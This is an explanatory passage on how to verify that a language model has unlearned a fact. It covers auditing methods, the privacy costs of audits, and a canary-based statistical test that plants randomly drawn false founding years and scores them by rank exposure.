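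A model can retain traces of unlearning without retaining the association itself. For example, the gradient may show that someone targeted the founding date of the WHO without showing that the date was 1948. That model could still pass under Deeb and Roger's definition, which concerns only information about the answer. A tester could check for such information by pairing the question with 1947, 1948, 1949 and other years and calculating the gradient for each. If 1948 stands out in a way that it doesn't in a reference model, the weights still contain information about the answer.

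*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) turns such traces into evidence for the user. It notes that standard evaluations don't let people verify that a developer has deleted their data, and defines auditability as how clearly a comparison of the original and unlearned models separates the forget set from the retain set. None of the 11 existing methods it tested combined auditability with good forgetting, good performance on retained data and resistance to membership inference. Its own method therefore widens the separation after unlearning and hides it from ordinary users when the model runs. This signal can show that a developer applied the procedure to the right texts, but it is poor evidence that the information is gone, because training adds it on purpose.

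In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aim to test for forgetting itself, with an audit that draws on the idea of a "proof of ignorance". It requires neither a retrained reference model nor changes to the original training. They tested ten unlearning methods across six datasets and found that retraining and finetuning could work. Methods that reverse the training objective damaged the model without making it truly unlearn. Fisher and Hessian methods, which estimate each example's influence, also failed, even those with formal certificates.

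Sarmasarkar and colleagues also found that Hessian-based unlearning performed badly, but they reached the opposite conclusion from Ye and colleagues about finetuning with the retain set. The two audits may have used different versions of the method, and their standards differ. In the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, a method does badly if an auditor can tell from the final model which batches it was trained on, even if no one could recover their content. Ye and colleagues report that finetuning can achieve unlearning even when the target data remain in the original dataset, which suggests that their audit measures what the model can still do with the data more than whether it ever used them.

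An audit can also compromise privacy. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, consider a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer may fake the evidence, and the auditor may use the queries to learn private facts about the training data. The paper offers a mathematical proof that auditing a model through its behaviour reduces privacy. More thorough testing may therefore expose some of the information that someone wanted removed.

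### Showing that a model has not learned 1949

It is hardest to show that a model has *not* acquired a particular false association, such as 1949 as the founding year of the WHO. Suppose a developer trains a model on wrong answers to make it unlearn the correct year, 1948. Before this training, the model gives a probability of 70% to 1948, 5% to 1949 and 25% to all other years combined. Afterwards, the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 70%.

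The probability of 1949 has quadrupled, mostly because the probability of 1948 fell. Among the years other than 1948, the share of 1949 rose from 17% (5 out of 30) to 22% (20 out of 90). The model may have learned a little about 1949 from the wrong answers, or the training may have moved probability from 1948 to the years closest to it, including 1949.

A low probability for 1949 wouldn't show that the association is absent either. The model may hold both years, giving 1948 when asked directly but using 1949 in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues' model similarly seemed to hold two laws of gravity. If the tester chose 1949 because it was plausible, there is also no neutral standard for how probable it should be, because 1900 is too implausible for a fair comparison and each nearby year has associations of its own.

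The tester can create a neutral standard by choosing the false year at random before training. For the WHO, the candidates might be the 20 years from 1939 to 1959 other than 1948. The tester draws one, plants it in the training texts, and records the draw. After training, the tester ranks all 20 candidates by the probability the model gives them. If training has left no trace of which year was planted, the ranking can't depend on the draw, so the planted year is equally likely to be in any position. For k candidates,

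$$\Pr(\text{rank} \leq r) = \frac{r}{k}$$

This is the *null distribution*, the results to expect if the model has learned nothing about the planted year. It holds even if the model strongly prefers some years. The year 1946, when countries signed the WHO's constitution, might rank high whichever year the tester plants, but it is no more likely than any other candidate to be the planted year. The ranking leaves out the true year, 1948, so the test also works if the model still gives that answer.

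Carlini and colleagues developed this method to measure whether models memorize private data. They inserted randomly chosen canaries into the training text and defined a canary's *exposure* as

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 k - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

With 20 candidates, a planted year that ranks first has an exposure of 4.3, and one that ranks tenth has an exposure of 1. If the model has learned nothing about the planted year, the chance that its exposure is at least x is roughly 2⁻ˣ, so the median exposure is about 1.

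In one experiment, the canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017", with the number chosen from a billion possibilities. After training, it ranked first, with an exposure of about 30. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, a canary that appeared 10,000 times in the training data reached an exposure of 10, so it ranked ahead of about 99.9% of the alternatives but was still an unlikely output.

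For a single organization with 20 candidates, the planted year will rank first by luck 5% of the time, and an unremarkable rank says little. The test becomes much more informative with many organizations and a separate draw for each. Suppose a tester plants false years for 200 organizations and finds that ten of them rank first, which is exactly the number expected by chance. The 95% upper limit on the rate of first places is about 8.3%. If a share f of the false years ranks first because of training and the rest rank at random, then

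$$f + \frac{1 - f}{20} \leq 0.083$$

so f is at most about 3.5%. The tester can't conclude that the model acquired none of the false years, but can conclude with 95% confidence that training pushed no more than about 3.5% of them to the top. If the true share had been 10%, about 29 planted years would have ranked first instead of ten.

This limit applies only to the score the tester used. A planted year might have little effect on output probabilities but stand out in the activations or return quickly in a relearning test. The same null distribution applies to any score, as long as the scoring doesn't use the draw. A tester could rank the candidates by a probe's output, or train a separate copy of the model on each year and rank them by how fast the copies learn. But each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent scores, the planted year for a single organization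 would rank first on at least one of them 40% of the time by luck.

With random planting, a tester can carry out the coin toss in Deeb and Roger's thought experiment, but the planting has to happen before training. If a developer chose 1949 for its plausibility and has already trained the model on it, the tester can't create the null distribution afterwards. Developers who unlearn facts by training on wrong answers could avoid this problem by drawing those answers at random and recording the candidates.

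The result also depends on when the planted years appeared in training and how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changed. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on codes that each appeared eight times. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.68 for codes that appeared in the first fifth of training and 13.29, the maximum, for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, median exposure was higher for the early codes, at 8.76, than for the late ones, at 1.32.

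A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the data also included canaries that appeared more often. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore warn that a low risk under one procedure is not enough evidence of a low risk under another. If a tester plants false years early in training and finds no sign that the model learned them, the model might still learn the same years from later texts.
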